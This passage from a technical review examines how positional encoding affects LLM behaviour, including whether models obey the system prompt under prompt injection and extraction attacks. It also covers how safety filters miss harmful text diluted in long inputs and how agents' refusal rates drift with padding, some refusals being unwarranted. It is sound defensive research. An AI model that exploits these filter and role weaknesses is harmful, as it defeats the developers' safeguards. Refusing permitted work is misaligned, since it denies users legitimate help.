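| Facts about celebrities | 95.0% | 73.0% | 95.5% |

The first four tasks require information from the prompt, and the rest require stored facts. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same contrast. Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values matter mainly for contextual knowledge.

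### How selective the damage was

The contrast holds, but it is less clear than the results on the city questions suggest. Those questions are yes-or-no, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 3 8B lost 23% of its advantage over guessing, and its accuracy on the other kinds of facts fell further.

The disrupted model scored 11% on the film reviews, where guessing would score about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its text also became very repetitive. Some of the lost accuracy on prompt-based tasks may therefore come from a general breakdown in the model's writing rather than from an inability to use the prompt.

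The control is also weak, because replacing small numbers changes a query very little. Suppose one coordinate is 20 and the other 127 are about 1. The large coordinate makes up 76% of the query's squared length, while 20 of the small ones together make up less than 4%. The control therefore can't separate the effect of these particular coordinates from the effect of a large change to attention. Any large change would probably hurt passkey retrieval, which depends on finding one distant token, more than it would hurt answering a short factual question.

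Another experiment tested more directly whether the models relied on the prompt or on knowledge from training. The prompt said that geography had changed and that New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still a city in the United States. On such questions, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B matched the real facts about half the time when unmodified, and more often with the large values replaced. The disruption evidently made the models less likely to follow the misleading prompt, although any damage that hid the earlier sentence from them could have had this effect.

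Jin and colleagues also compared ways of compressing Llama 3 8B by storing its numbers with fewer bits. GPTQ, which does not protect the large values, reduced accuracy on math problems to about 75% of the original level and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which protect those values, preserved both. A general breakdown is less likely to explain this result because the intervention is gentler. But a chain of arithmetic may simply be more sensitive to small errors than a yes-or-no question.

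### Why the slow pairs matter

The large values are in the slowly rotating pairs, which Barbero and colleagues linked to content matching. When the relevant token could be anywhere in the prompt, a fast pair helps little because its contribution to the attention score is positive at some distances and negative at others. Training can therefore reliably strengthen a content match only by enlarging the slow pairs.

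Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this explanation by training a single attention head to look up values by their keys, once with RoPE and once without. With RoPE, the head learned small weights for the fast coordinates. Removing those coordinates barely changed its error, while removing the slow ones increased it greatly. The head trained without RoPE showed neither pattern. This matched comparison supports the claim that RoPE causes the concentration, at least in a very small model.

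The next experiment removed coordinates from the queries of retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to answer each question from 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The 20th document was closest to the question.

| Coordinates removed, out of 128 | Answer in 1st document | 10th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 53.2% | 48.6% | 54.1% |
| 32 fastest | 59.5% | 52.8% | 47.9% | 53.4% |
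| 16 slowest | 13.8% | 17.3% | 52.0% | 27.7% |
| 32 slowest | 4.1% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 15.2% |

Without the 16 slowest coordinates, the model could still use the nearest document but rarely the distant ones. The pattern was weaker in OLMo-2 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was, so the slow coordinates are not always used only for long distances.

Bayram repeated the test with better controls. In 30 retrieval heads of OLMo-2, removing the 32 slowest coordinates reduced needle retrieval from 100% to 18%, while removing 32 random ones reduced it to 98%. Removing only 16 slow coordinates lowered retrieval to 88.5% and raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.9%. The same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect on retrieval. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity rose by 10%, so the slow coordinates in that model also matter for predicting ordinary text. Retrieval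 fell in all five models Bayram tested.

Bayram found that removing the 16 coordinates with the largest query weights left OLMo-2's retrieval at 100%, which fits less well with the emphasis on large values. This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' findings, because they measured activations rather than weights and Bayram changed only 30 heads. Still, a coordinate's rotation speed may indicate its role in retrieval better than its size does.

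### The same disruption without RoPE

GPT-2 learns from examples in its prompt even though it lacks the pattern of large values, which is evidence that models don't need these values to use a prompt. An informal follow-up experiment in 2026 provides a closer comparison, between Llama 2 7B and a version of the same model converted with DroPE, which removes RoPE after pretraining and then briefly continues training.

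The converted model had 39% fewer massive values in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys. The largest coordinate in each head was then replaced, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

| Task | Items | RoPE | RoPE, disrupted | RoPE removed | RoPE removed, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey retrieval | 20 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Film reviews | 100 | 44% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Facts about cities | 200 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 79.0% | 88.5% |
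| Facts about sports | 100 | 60% | 52% | 73% | 67% |

In the most important result, disrupting the large values eliminated passkey retrieval in the RoPE model but had no measurable effect on it in the converted model. With 20 items, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 12 correct answers. RoPE therefore seems to encourage models to use context through large values, but these values don't seem to be necessary for using context.

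The other rows are harder to interpret. Both models scored below 50% on film reviews before any disruption, so that test is almost no help in measuring how well they use a review. The city questions also weaken the original distinction between the two kinds of knowledge, because the disruption impaired the RoPE model's recall of stored facts. Its accuracy fell from 39.5 points above guessing to 7.5, a loss of about 80% of its advantage.

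In a separate test, setting all massive coordinates to zero raised perplexity from 1.30 to 1,508 in the RoPE model, but only from 1.49 to 22.7 in the converted one. Zeroing random coordinates had almost no effect on either model. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the converted model had fewer massive coordinates to zero. A starting perplexity of 1.30 is implausibly low for unfamiliar prose, but the test passages included well-known novels and repetitive text, which the model could probably predict from memory or by copying.

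All these results come from one model. The converted version was also worse at passkey retrieval to begin with, so removing RoPE may have reduced the ability that the test measures.

### What an intervention can prove

An intervention can prove that a trained model relies on a component, given how the rest of the model works. It can't show how the model would have developed with another encoding. To see why, let $W_E$ stand for the weights that training produces with encoding $E$, and let $B(W,E)$ be the model's accuracy on some task. Disrupting a RoPE model measures

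$$B(W_{\text{RoPE}}, \text{RoPE}) - B(\widetilde{W}_{\text{RoPE}}, \text{RoPE}),$$

where the tilde marks the damaged model. The effect of choosing RoPE over NoPE is

$$B(W_{\text{RoPE}}, \text{RoPE}) - B(W_{\text{NoPE}}, \text{NoPE}).$$

The first formula removes a component that the rest of the model was trained to use, whereas with the second, the model could have learned a different solution during training. The damage in the first case can overstate the component's importance, because the altered queries may be unlike anything that later layers received in training.

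DroPE falls between the two cases because the converted model starts from $W_{\text{RoPE}}$ and then adapts to having no rotations. Its passkey score shows that brief training can reach another solution. A model trained without RoPE from the start might use its prompt in yet another way. Only matched training runs can show whether it does, and among these studies only Chiang and Yogatama's single-head experiment includes one.

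### Heads that attend to the first token

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) shows how easily an explanation based on the encoding can be wrong. It studied four models from BLOOM, a family that uses ALiBi, and found that many heads give most of their attention to the first token. The share of such heads ranged from 44% in the smallest model (560 million parameters) to 31% in the largest (7.1 billion). Most of them give the first token more than 80% of their attention, which makes them extreme attention sinks.

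Schallon attributes this to ALiBi. The affected heads are mostly those with the gentlest slopes in each layer, although Schallon describes them as having the steepest. In the 16-head models, they are mostly numbers 9 to 15, whose slopes the paper lists as running from about 0.03 down to 0.004. Schröder and colleagues also report that slopes in BLOOM get gentler as the head number increases.

The correct order suggests a simpler explanation. ALiBi penalizes attention to the first token most, because that token is the furthest away. In heads with steep slopes, the penalty makes the first token's weight negligible early in the text, so only heads with gentle slopes can still attend to it. ALiBi therefore seems to determine which heads can become sinks, but it does not push them toward the first token.

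Retraining supports this reading. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon reset the query, key and value weights of the affected heads to random numbers, set their output to zero and trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 of the model's 384 heads met his criteria for a healthy head, up from 242. The slopes had not changed, so ALiBi does not force these heads to attend to the first token. Training the heads without resetting them restored none of them.

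Repairing the heads did not clearly improve the model. Perplexity on the training text improved from 17.0 to 15.1, but perplexity on 12 varied test prompts worsened from 21.5 to 28.8. When Schallon trained the heads on ordinary web text instead, perplexity on other web text improved from 32.4 to 29.3, but perplexity on the varied prompts again worsened. Some of the improvement probably comes from further training on similar text. Resetting 14 healthy heads along with the affected ones lowered perplexity on the training text even more, at least briefly, which is hard to attribute to repair.

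The original heads may not have been faulty. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) presents many first-token heads as largely redundant, while Schallon describes them as dormant capacity. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests instead that attending to the first token lets a head do almost nothing until it is needed. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the opening marker by default and becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. A head like this could fail Schallon's test on most texts and still be working normally.

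### Two edits that reduce position bias

Other researchers have changed how a model handles position to make it less sensitive to prompt order. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied prompts with a few labeled sentences followed by one to classify. They replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn what the labels meant from the examples. In Llama 7B and GPT-J, just 12 attention heads were responsible for much of this learning. Disabling the six that favored the correct label lowered Llama's accuracy from 86% to almost zero when that label was "foo", and from 89% to 35% when it was "bar".

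These heads gave extra attention to later examples, so the order of the examples affected the answer. Yu and Ananiadou removed the positional term from the 12 heads and measured accuracy with four different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders fell by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J, while the differences in attention fell by about 40% and 38%.

Most of the sensitivity to order therefore remained. Yu and Ananiadou attribute it to earlier layers, where the final token gathers more information from some examples than from others. The 12 heads receive this uneven mixture even when they no longer use position themselves.

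The second edit acts on position information that the causal mask creates. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for residual stream coordinates whose values rise or fall steadily through the text. They averaged each model's activations over 2,000 random strings, which largely canceled the effects of content and left those of position. Coordinate 213 in Mistral 7B behaves this way, and lowering its value for one entry in a list made the model attend to that entry much more.

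Their method shrinks, removes or reverses one such coordinate in the middle layers, and only in the attention computation for the prompt's last token. They tested it on eight models. One of the tasks was to find one key among 140 and return its value. The table shows accuracy before and after the edit for three of the models.

| Model | Key at the start | In the middle | At the end | Average of five positions |
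|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 98.6% → 97.6% | 62.4% → 97.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 82.3% → 97.5% |
| MPT-30B | 71.4% → 99.0% | 31.6% → 48.6% | 74.0% → 69.4% | 50.7% → 65.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.2% → 41.2% | 70.4% → 49.6% | 86.8% → 84.8% | 71.0% → 53.9% |

The average gain reached 15.2 points on this task and 9.3 points on questions with 20 documents. Yu and colleagues chose the coordinate for each model using 100 examples of the same kind of task, but the large loss in Llama 2 13B shows that the edit is still not safe for every model. General knowledge scores hardly changed in the three models they checked. They expect little benefit for newer models such as Qwen2.5, which already retrieve almost perfectly on these tests.

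Further experiments on Mistral 7B traced the coordinate to the causal mask. Subtracting 200 from the position IDs of tokens 400 to 600 barely changed it, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 changed it sharply. In the retrieval task, preventing the relevant entry from attending to earlier text in the early layers raised later attention to that entry wherever it appeared, and also raised accuracy. Giving the relevant entry the last entry's position IDs helped less, and giving it the first entry's position IDs hurt when it was near the end.

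Yu and colleagues found similar coordinates in MPT-30B, which uses ALiBi, and in a small model with no positional encoding. Replacing RoPE with another encoding would therefore probably not remove this source of position bias.

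## Position numbers and obedience to the system prompt

In most applications built on a language model, the developer writes a system prompt, the user adds a message, and tools may add web pages or emails. The software joins all of this into one stream of tokens, with special markers at the boundaries, and the model processes every token with the same weights. If the system prompt says to summarize an email and the email contains an instruction, the model should summarize the instruction, not carry it out. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in such text, hoping the model will obey them.

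The system prompt nearly always comes first, so position is an easy cue to whether a token belongs to it. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models relied on this cue. Changing the position IDs without changing the text weakened the models' obedience to the system prompt.

### Training on harmless examples

Developers often train models to resist prompt injection by showing them examples of it. A model can pass such training by recognizing suspicious wording, regardless of who wrote it. Wang and colleagues tested for this in a version of GPT-3.5 trained this way. The system prompts told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either to the user's message, where it has no authority, or to the system prompt, where it does. The tuned model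 refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so the training had made the model less sensitive to where the sentence came from.

For their main experiments, the researchers therefore trained only on harmless text and used attacks only in the tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions, and later repeated the work with Gemma-2-9B. Each user message could be read as either data or a request. In one example, the system prompt contains an instruction to label the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is the label "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

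In the tests, the system prompt instructed the model to guard a password. Three sets of adversarial messages tried to extract the system prompt, and a fourth tried to gain access without the password. Fine-tuning raised Llama's success rates against the four sets from 0–10% to 33–90%.

Some of this success came from the tuned model recognizing system instructions by the type of task instead of by their role. It still obeyed users who asked for a grammar check, a task that resembled the system instructions in its training data, and its answers stayed largely the same when the researchers swapped the system and user texts. Adding swapped examples to the training data mostly fixed this and raised success to between 72% and 96%.

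### Authority near the start of the text

In both the training and the test data, the system prompt contained only the key instruction. Real system prompts often open with general remarks, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant. Wang and colleagues inserted harmless sentences of this kind before the key instruction, and the tuned Llama model's success rate on a simplified test fell from 100% to below 50%. The first few sentences caused most of the drop. The same sentences had a much smaller effect when they came after the key instruction.

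The added sentences changed the prompt's content as well as its positions, so the researchers ran two experiments to separate these effects. In one, they inserted blank filler tokens instead of sentences. In the other, they added nothing but raised the position IDs so that the key instruction was further from the opening tokens. In both experiments, the model obeyed the system prompt less and less as the distance grew.

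The second experiment is more informative. Every token can still attend to the same tokens as before, so the causal mask is unchanged and the effect must come through RoPE, the only part of these models that uses position IDs. Moving all the later tokens by the same amount also leaves the RoPE distances among them unchanged, so the key instruction is further from the opening tokens but no further from the user's message.

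Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gives special authority to the text closest to the start and treats everything after it more or less equally. If a general remark comes first, the model therefore gives the key instruction about the same authority as the user's message. They suspect that pretrained models identify the opening tokens easily, as attention sinks suggest, but identify role markers poorly because these are rare in pretraining text.

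The training method may have encouraged this shortcut. The researchers adjusted only the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and their examples always put the key instruction first. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can easily teach a model to link authority with position, but a model trained on more varied system prompts might rely on position less. The weakness shrank when the researchers added training examples with sentences inserted before the key instruction.

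### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues expected models to keep finding new shortcuts no matter how many the researchers patched, so they looked for a stronger signal of role. Their method leaves a gap of $d$ unused position IDs between the system prompt and the user's message. If the last system token has position ID $k$, the first user token gets $k+1+d$. The table shows a short prompt with the system instruction "Extract verbs from input" and a user message that begins with "Translate".

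| Token | Ordinary position ID | With a gap of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | 4 | 4 |
| verbs | 5 | 5 |
| from | 6 | 6 |
| input | 7 | 7 |
| End-of-turn marker | 8 | 8 |
| Start-of-header marker | 9 | 521 |
| user | 10 | 522 |
| End-of-header marker | 11 | 523 |
| Translate | 12 | 524 |

The distance between "Translate" and "input" grows from 5 to 517, while distances within each role stay the same. In Llama 3, the extra 512 positions turn RoPE's slowest pair by less than a tenth of a degree, so matching by content still works across the gap. The fastest pair makes almost 81.5 turns, so its contribution nearly reverses. Heads that are sensitive to distance can therefore learn to tell the two roles apart, at least in short prompts. In a user message much longer than the gap, the early part would also be more than 512 positions from the end, so distance alone would be a less reliable cue.

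The researchers tried five gaps from 64 to 1,024 and used validation loss to choose 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The table shows the share of adversarial messages that each model resisted. The Gandalf and TensorTrust messages come from online games in which players try to trick a model that guards a secret.

| Test | Llama, tuned | Llama, tuned with gap | Llama, tuned with swapped examples | Gemma, tuned | Gemma, tuned with gap |
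|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 62% | 96% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 37% | 72% | 37% | 50% |

The gains on TensorTrust extraction, which has 500 messages, are far too large to be sampling error. The loss on Gandalf Summarization is about six of 114 messages and could easily be due to chance, as could Llama's 4-point gain on hijacking. Training the embeddings of the role markers, a more obvious remedy, changed Llama's results by at most 3 points.

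On Llama, however, swapped examples helped at least as much as the gap on every test and far more on the two hardest. Stronger evidence for the gap comes from the tests with inserted sentences, where the researchers combined it with swapped examples. Gaps of 256 and 512 both beat the other methods, including training with randomly inserted sentences, on every set of attacks in both models.

The gap reduced accuracy only slightly. When users simply gave a right or wrong password, Llama's accuracy was 98% with ordinary fine-tuning, 97% with a gap of 256 and 96% with a gap of 512. Gemma scored 100% throughout. On general instructions, the original Llama model assigned slightly higher probability to the answers of the gap-trained versions than to those of the ordinarily fine-tuned version. This is only a rough measure of quality, but it showed no sign that the unusual numbering damaged the model.

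### Marking the role of every token

The gap uses position to signal role. Another approach leaves position alone and adds a separate signal to each token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that models confuse roles because the input to the attention layers represents only what a token is and where it stands. They add a learned vector for each of four roles (system, user, data and model output):

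$$x_m = e^{\text{token}}_m + e^{\text{role}}_{h_m}, \qquad h_m \in \{0,1,2,3\},$$

where $h_m$ is the role of token $m$. This resembles an absolute encoding, except that all tokens with the same role get the same vector. A system token therefore carries the same mark at position 5 as at position 5,000. For a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, the method adds only 16,384 parameters.

In the first tests, the role vectors raised average resistance to instructions hidden in data from 51% to 66% in a Llama 2 13B model trained without attacks. In Llama 3 8B models, they also made harmful requests less likely to succeed with two of the three training sets. Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges and found limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defense.

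In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) later compared the role vectors with ordinary markers and a written explanation of the roles, using six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that they trained on harmless examples. Averaged over the models, the role vectors changed the success rate of hidden instructions by between −2 and +6 points on four tests, so they gave no consistent protection. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input, but in later layers its accuracy fell to roughly that of the model without role vectors, which may explain the lack of consistent protection.

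Their own method rotates the vectors of data tokens instead of adding to them. It splits each vector into pairs of coordinates, as RoPE does with queries and keys, and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The rotated vector is at right angles to the original, because $x\cdot(-y)+y\cdot x=0$. The angle depends only on the token's role, and the rotation happens once, at the input. The method lowered the average attack success rate on the same four tests by between 6 and 18 points. The model followed hidden instructions almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave them the unrotated vectors used for real instructions, so the role signal itself was responsible for much of the protection.

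In *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, Kariyappa and Suh (2025) add a role vector at every layer. They compare this to the move from absolute encodings to RoPE, which acts in every layer. The table shows how often an attack optimized with the model's gradients succeeded after supervised fine-tuning.

| Role signal | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
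|---|---|---|---|
| Markers at the boundaries | 38% | 88% | 77% |
| Role vector at the input | 48% | 37% | 20% |
| Role vector at every layer | 4% | 23% | 11% |

Repeating the signal helped in all three models, which fits the finding that a role vector fades on its way through the layers.

A role vector may also help less in longer conversations. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on conflicts between the system prompt and the user. In single exchanges, a version trained with Wu and colleagues' role vectors scored 26.8%, compared with 15.1% for the standard model. In longer conversations it scored 12.6%, compared with 31.2% for the standard model. It also did much worse when the instructions did not conflict, so part of the loss is probably because it follows instructions less well in general.

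These methods bear on position only indirectly, by showing that a model can use a role signal that doesn't depend on it. None of these studies inserted harmless sentences before the key instruction, so they don't show whether a role vector would stop a model from relying on how close the instruction is to the start. Wang and colleagues suggest using their own tests to find out.

### Position as a cue in other models

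Wang and colleagues' models learned their shortcut from a small, artificial training set. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for a similar cue in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, without training it further. They placed the same passages at the same positions inside each role's markers and trained a linear probe to recognize the role from the model's internal vectors. Only the markers differed between roles, so the probe could learn only their effect.

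They then removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a real system prompt with the correct markers at token 100. The probe assigned the unmarked text at the very start a nearly 100% probability of being system text, and this probability fell almost steadily with position. The real system prompt got only about 5%. For this model, an early position evidently produced a much stronger "system" signal than the markers did.

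On 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of the probe's system and user scores also had some power to predict which one the model would follow. Given one prompt where the model followed the system and one where it followed the user, the ratio would tell them apart correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the number of tokens.

Ye and colleagues present this as confirmation of the earlier hypothesis, but their evidence comes from only one model. They also moved text instead of changing position IDs, so the signal could equally come from the causal mask or the positional encoding. Writing style can be a misleading cue too. In four models, the probe still classified text written in a user's style as user text when it appeared inside tool-output markers.

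Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) show in *Position, Role or Label?* that models often follow a conflicting instruction over a system prompt in its usual place at the start, so nearness to the start does not always give text authority. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as different styles for naming fields, and varied the order, role and label of each instruction while keeping its wording fixed. They ran most of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations.

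When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one of the two. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first line 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 configurations they usually followed the later message. When a line at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model usually followed the later message, but the gpt-oss models usually followed the line in the system message.

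The system role did not reliably help either. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the models followed the developer's line less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a labeled user message in the same place. The difference was between 6 and 49 points in all 26 configurations.

These findings do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who trained their models to treat everything from the user as data. Laddha and colleagues tested models that normally have to obey users as well as the system prompt, so a later message may look like a legitimate update. Laddha and colleagues also did not change position IDs, so their results show how models respond to order but not which part of the architecture is responsible.

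In longer conversations, a preference for recent text may also reduce the system prompt's influence. Liu and colleagues measured the influence of each role's text by deleting it and recording how much the next-token probabilities changed. In conversations with several turns, the system prompt had on average no more influence than the user's text, even when the model obeyed the system prompt. They attribute this to a bias toward recent text, but it could also be because such conversations contain more text from the user.

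### The same gap under other encodings

The experiment with shifted position IDs is the strongest evidence here that positional encoding can affect a safety-relevant disposition. The model became less likely to prioritize the system prompt over the user, even though the text, weights and causal mask stayed the same. But Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both use RoPE, so the experiment cannot show whether a model with another encoding would be more or less likely to obey the system prompt.

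The gap in position numbers would work differently in models that encode position differently. A NoPE model has no position IDs to change, although inserted sentences could still affect it through the causal mask. In a hybrid with RoPE only in its local layers, the gap would affect attention only between tokens close enough to share a window. A model with learned absolute position vectors would need trained vectors for the higher numbers.

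A gap that strengthens the system prompt under RoPE could weaken it under ALiBi. An extra 512 positions would subtract 2 points from the attention score of every system token even in a head with a slope of 1/256, which cuts the token's unnormalized weight to 14% of what it was. In a head with a slope of 1/2, the penalty would be 256 points, and the system prompt would receive effectively no attention. Fine-tuning might compensate in the heads with shallow slopes.

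A direct comparison would need models that differ only in their encoding, all fine-tuned on the same role examples and tested with the same inserted sentences. Instruction-tuned versions of Enouen and Galhotra's matched models could be a starting point.

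## Refusals and safety filters on long inputs

Input length changes how safely language models behave, but positional encoding probably explains only a small part of the change. Safety filters miss far more harmful content in long texts, mainly because the surrounding harmless text obscures it. AI agents can refuse more or less often as the input grows, depending on the model. The evidence about encoding is indirect, because no known study compares refusals in models that differ only in their encoding.

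### Safety filters miss more in long texts

Many developers run a safety filter, or guardrail, alongside their main model. The filter is a separate model, usually trained on short texts, that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested such filters on long texts by hiding a short passage in harmless Wikipedia text. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, and they placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between.

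The study tested 13 filters, two of them at both strict and loose settings. The share of unsafe passages the filters caught fell by an average of 50.1 percentage points from the shortest texts to the longest, while the share of safe passages they let through fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows the share of unsafe passages caught by seven of the filters.

| Filter | Base model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
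|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | gpt-oss-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| GuardReasoner | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

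Four of these filters started from Llama 3.1 8B and share its positional encoding, yet their losses range from 39 to 61 points. Most of that variation must come from how their developers fine-tuned them. The researchers also counted outputs with no valid label as errors, and these made up about 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length.

### Separating dilution from length

Adding text around an unsafe passage dilutes it, so that it makes up a smaller share of the input, and also makes the input cover more positions. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs filled entirely with copies of the unsafe passage. As these inputs grew longer, detection fell 17.9 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%. With harmless filler, it fell 50.9 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%, so dilution is the main cause of the decline. These averages count each filter once, in its strict setting,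 so they differ slightly from the overall average.

Unfamiliar positions could account for roughly the remaining 17.9 points at most, because that figure also includes other effects of length, such as the limit of the context window. ShieldGemma, for example, is based on Gemma 2, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, while a text of 32,768 English words is more than 40,000 tokens. With harmless filler, ShieldGemma labeled every input of 16,384 words or more as safe.

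The control also can't distinguish dilution from weaker attention to distant text. When copies of the unsafe passage fill the input, one copy is always close to the point where the filter makes its decision, so the filter doesn't need to use distant text. If the encoding weakens attention to distant text, detection gets worse only with harmless filler, just as it would with dilution.

When the amount of filler stayed the same, the filters caught more of the unsafe passages at the two ends of a prompt than in between. The gap was 30.9 percentage points in prompts of 16,384 words and 6.7 points in prompts of 256 words. This is the lost-in-the-middle effect, and the encoding is not its only cause, so the gap does not measure the encoding's influence. The gap also varied widely by filter. At lengths of 8,192 and 16,384 words, it averaged 44 points for one filter based on Gemma 3, while PolyGuard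 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard were much less sensitive to placement.

Chen and colleagues then looked at attention inside six filters. From the shortest to the longest inputs, the share of the deciding token's attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. It did not fall in inputs with repeated passages. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, masking the harmless filler from attention raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. An attention mask normally leaves position IDs unchanged. If it did so here, the unsafe passage was as far away as before, and the improvement would be good evidence that competing text harms detection more than distance does.

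Positional encoding can still affect dilution, as ALiBi's distance penalty does. But the study only tested filters from models with RoPE or a hybrid encoding, so it cannot show whether another encoding would help.

A simpler remedy is to split the text into short pieces and flag the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. The six filters' average F1 score, which combines missed passages and false alarms, had fallen from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. Checking 256-word pieces brought it back to 78.1. Splitting also causes more false alarms. In a version that adjusts the piece size to the input, the share of safe texts flagged as unsafe rose from 17% to 29%.

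### Agents' refusals can rise or fall

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools. They gave four models harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens placed after the task, refusals changed in different ways:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than at 200,000.
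- Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. The paper's abstract gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the main text describes it as half the original rate, which would be about 40%.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as the input approached its limit of 128,000.
- GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate, which did not fall with up to 150,000 tokens.

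Developers advertise context windows of 1 million tokens for GPT-4.1-nano and 2 million for Grok 4 Fast, so these changes occurred well within the supported range.

A change in how often a model refuses does not necessarily mean a change in safety. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless versions of the tasks also fell to zero. GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless versions fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions that rest on a false premise. As inputs grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku went from refusing none of these questions to refusing 89.6% of them, while sycophancy (agreeing with the user's mistake) did not increase.

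On harmful tasks, the performance of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast dropped faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that RoPE and sliding windows may handle very distant tokens poorly. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a learned preference for recent text would have the same effect. They also accessed the models through commercial services, which may add their own safety filters.

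Results from long conversations are even harder to interpret. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% to about 45% within 11 turns. But the earlier turns contained unsafe messages as well as extra text, and according to the paper, accumulated context may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

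*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compares harmful requests that the text states outright with ones that a model has to infer from several passages. The study tested 15 models and counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request. The table shows the average share of safe responses.

| Harmful aim | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
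|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Only implied | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Having to infer the aim lowered safety by 45 points even without padding, so most of the loss was unrelated to length. The first 16,000 tokens of padding lowered it by another 12 points, and the next 48,000 by only one more. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking instead became safer when the aim was implied, rising from 44% without padding to 60% at 64,000 tokens.

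Fu and colleagues moved the relevant passages among four regions of the text, from start to end, and found that position made little difference to safety, with no clear dip in the middle. They ran this test on only one model, gpt-oss-120b.

The spacing between the passages did affect how often that model responded safely. On inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, 86% of its responses were safe when the passages were next to each other and 68% when they were spread over the whole text. Spreading them over only a quarter of the text also gave 68%, so the effect did not grow steadily with distance. In gpt-oss-20b, which has the same type of positional encoding, the rates for the three arrangements differed by less than two percentage points. The encoding alone therefore cannot explain the effect of spacing.

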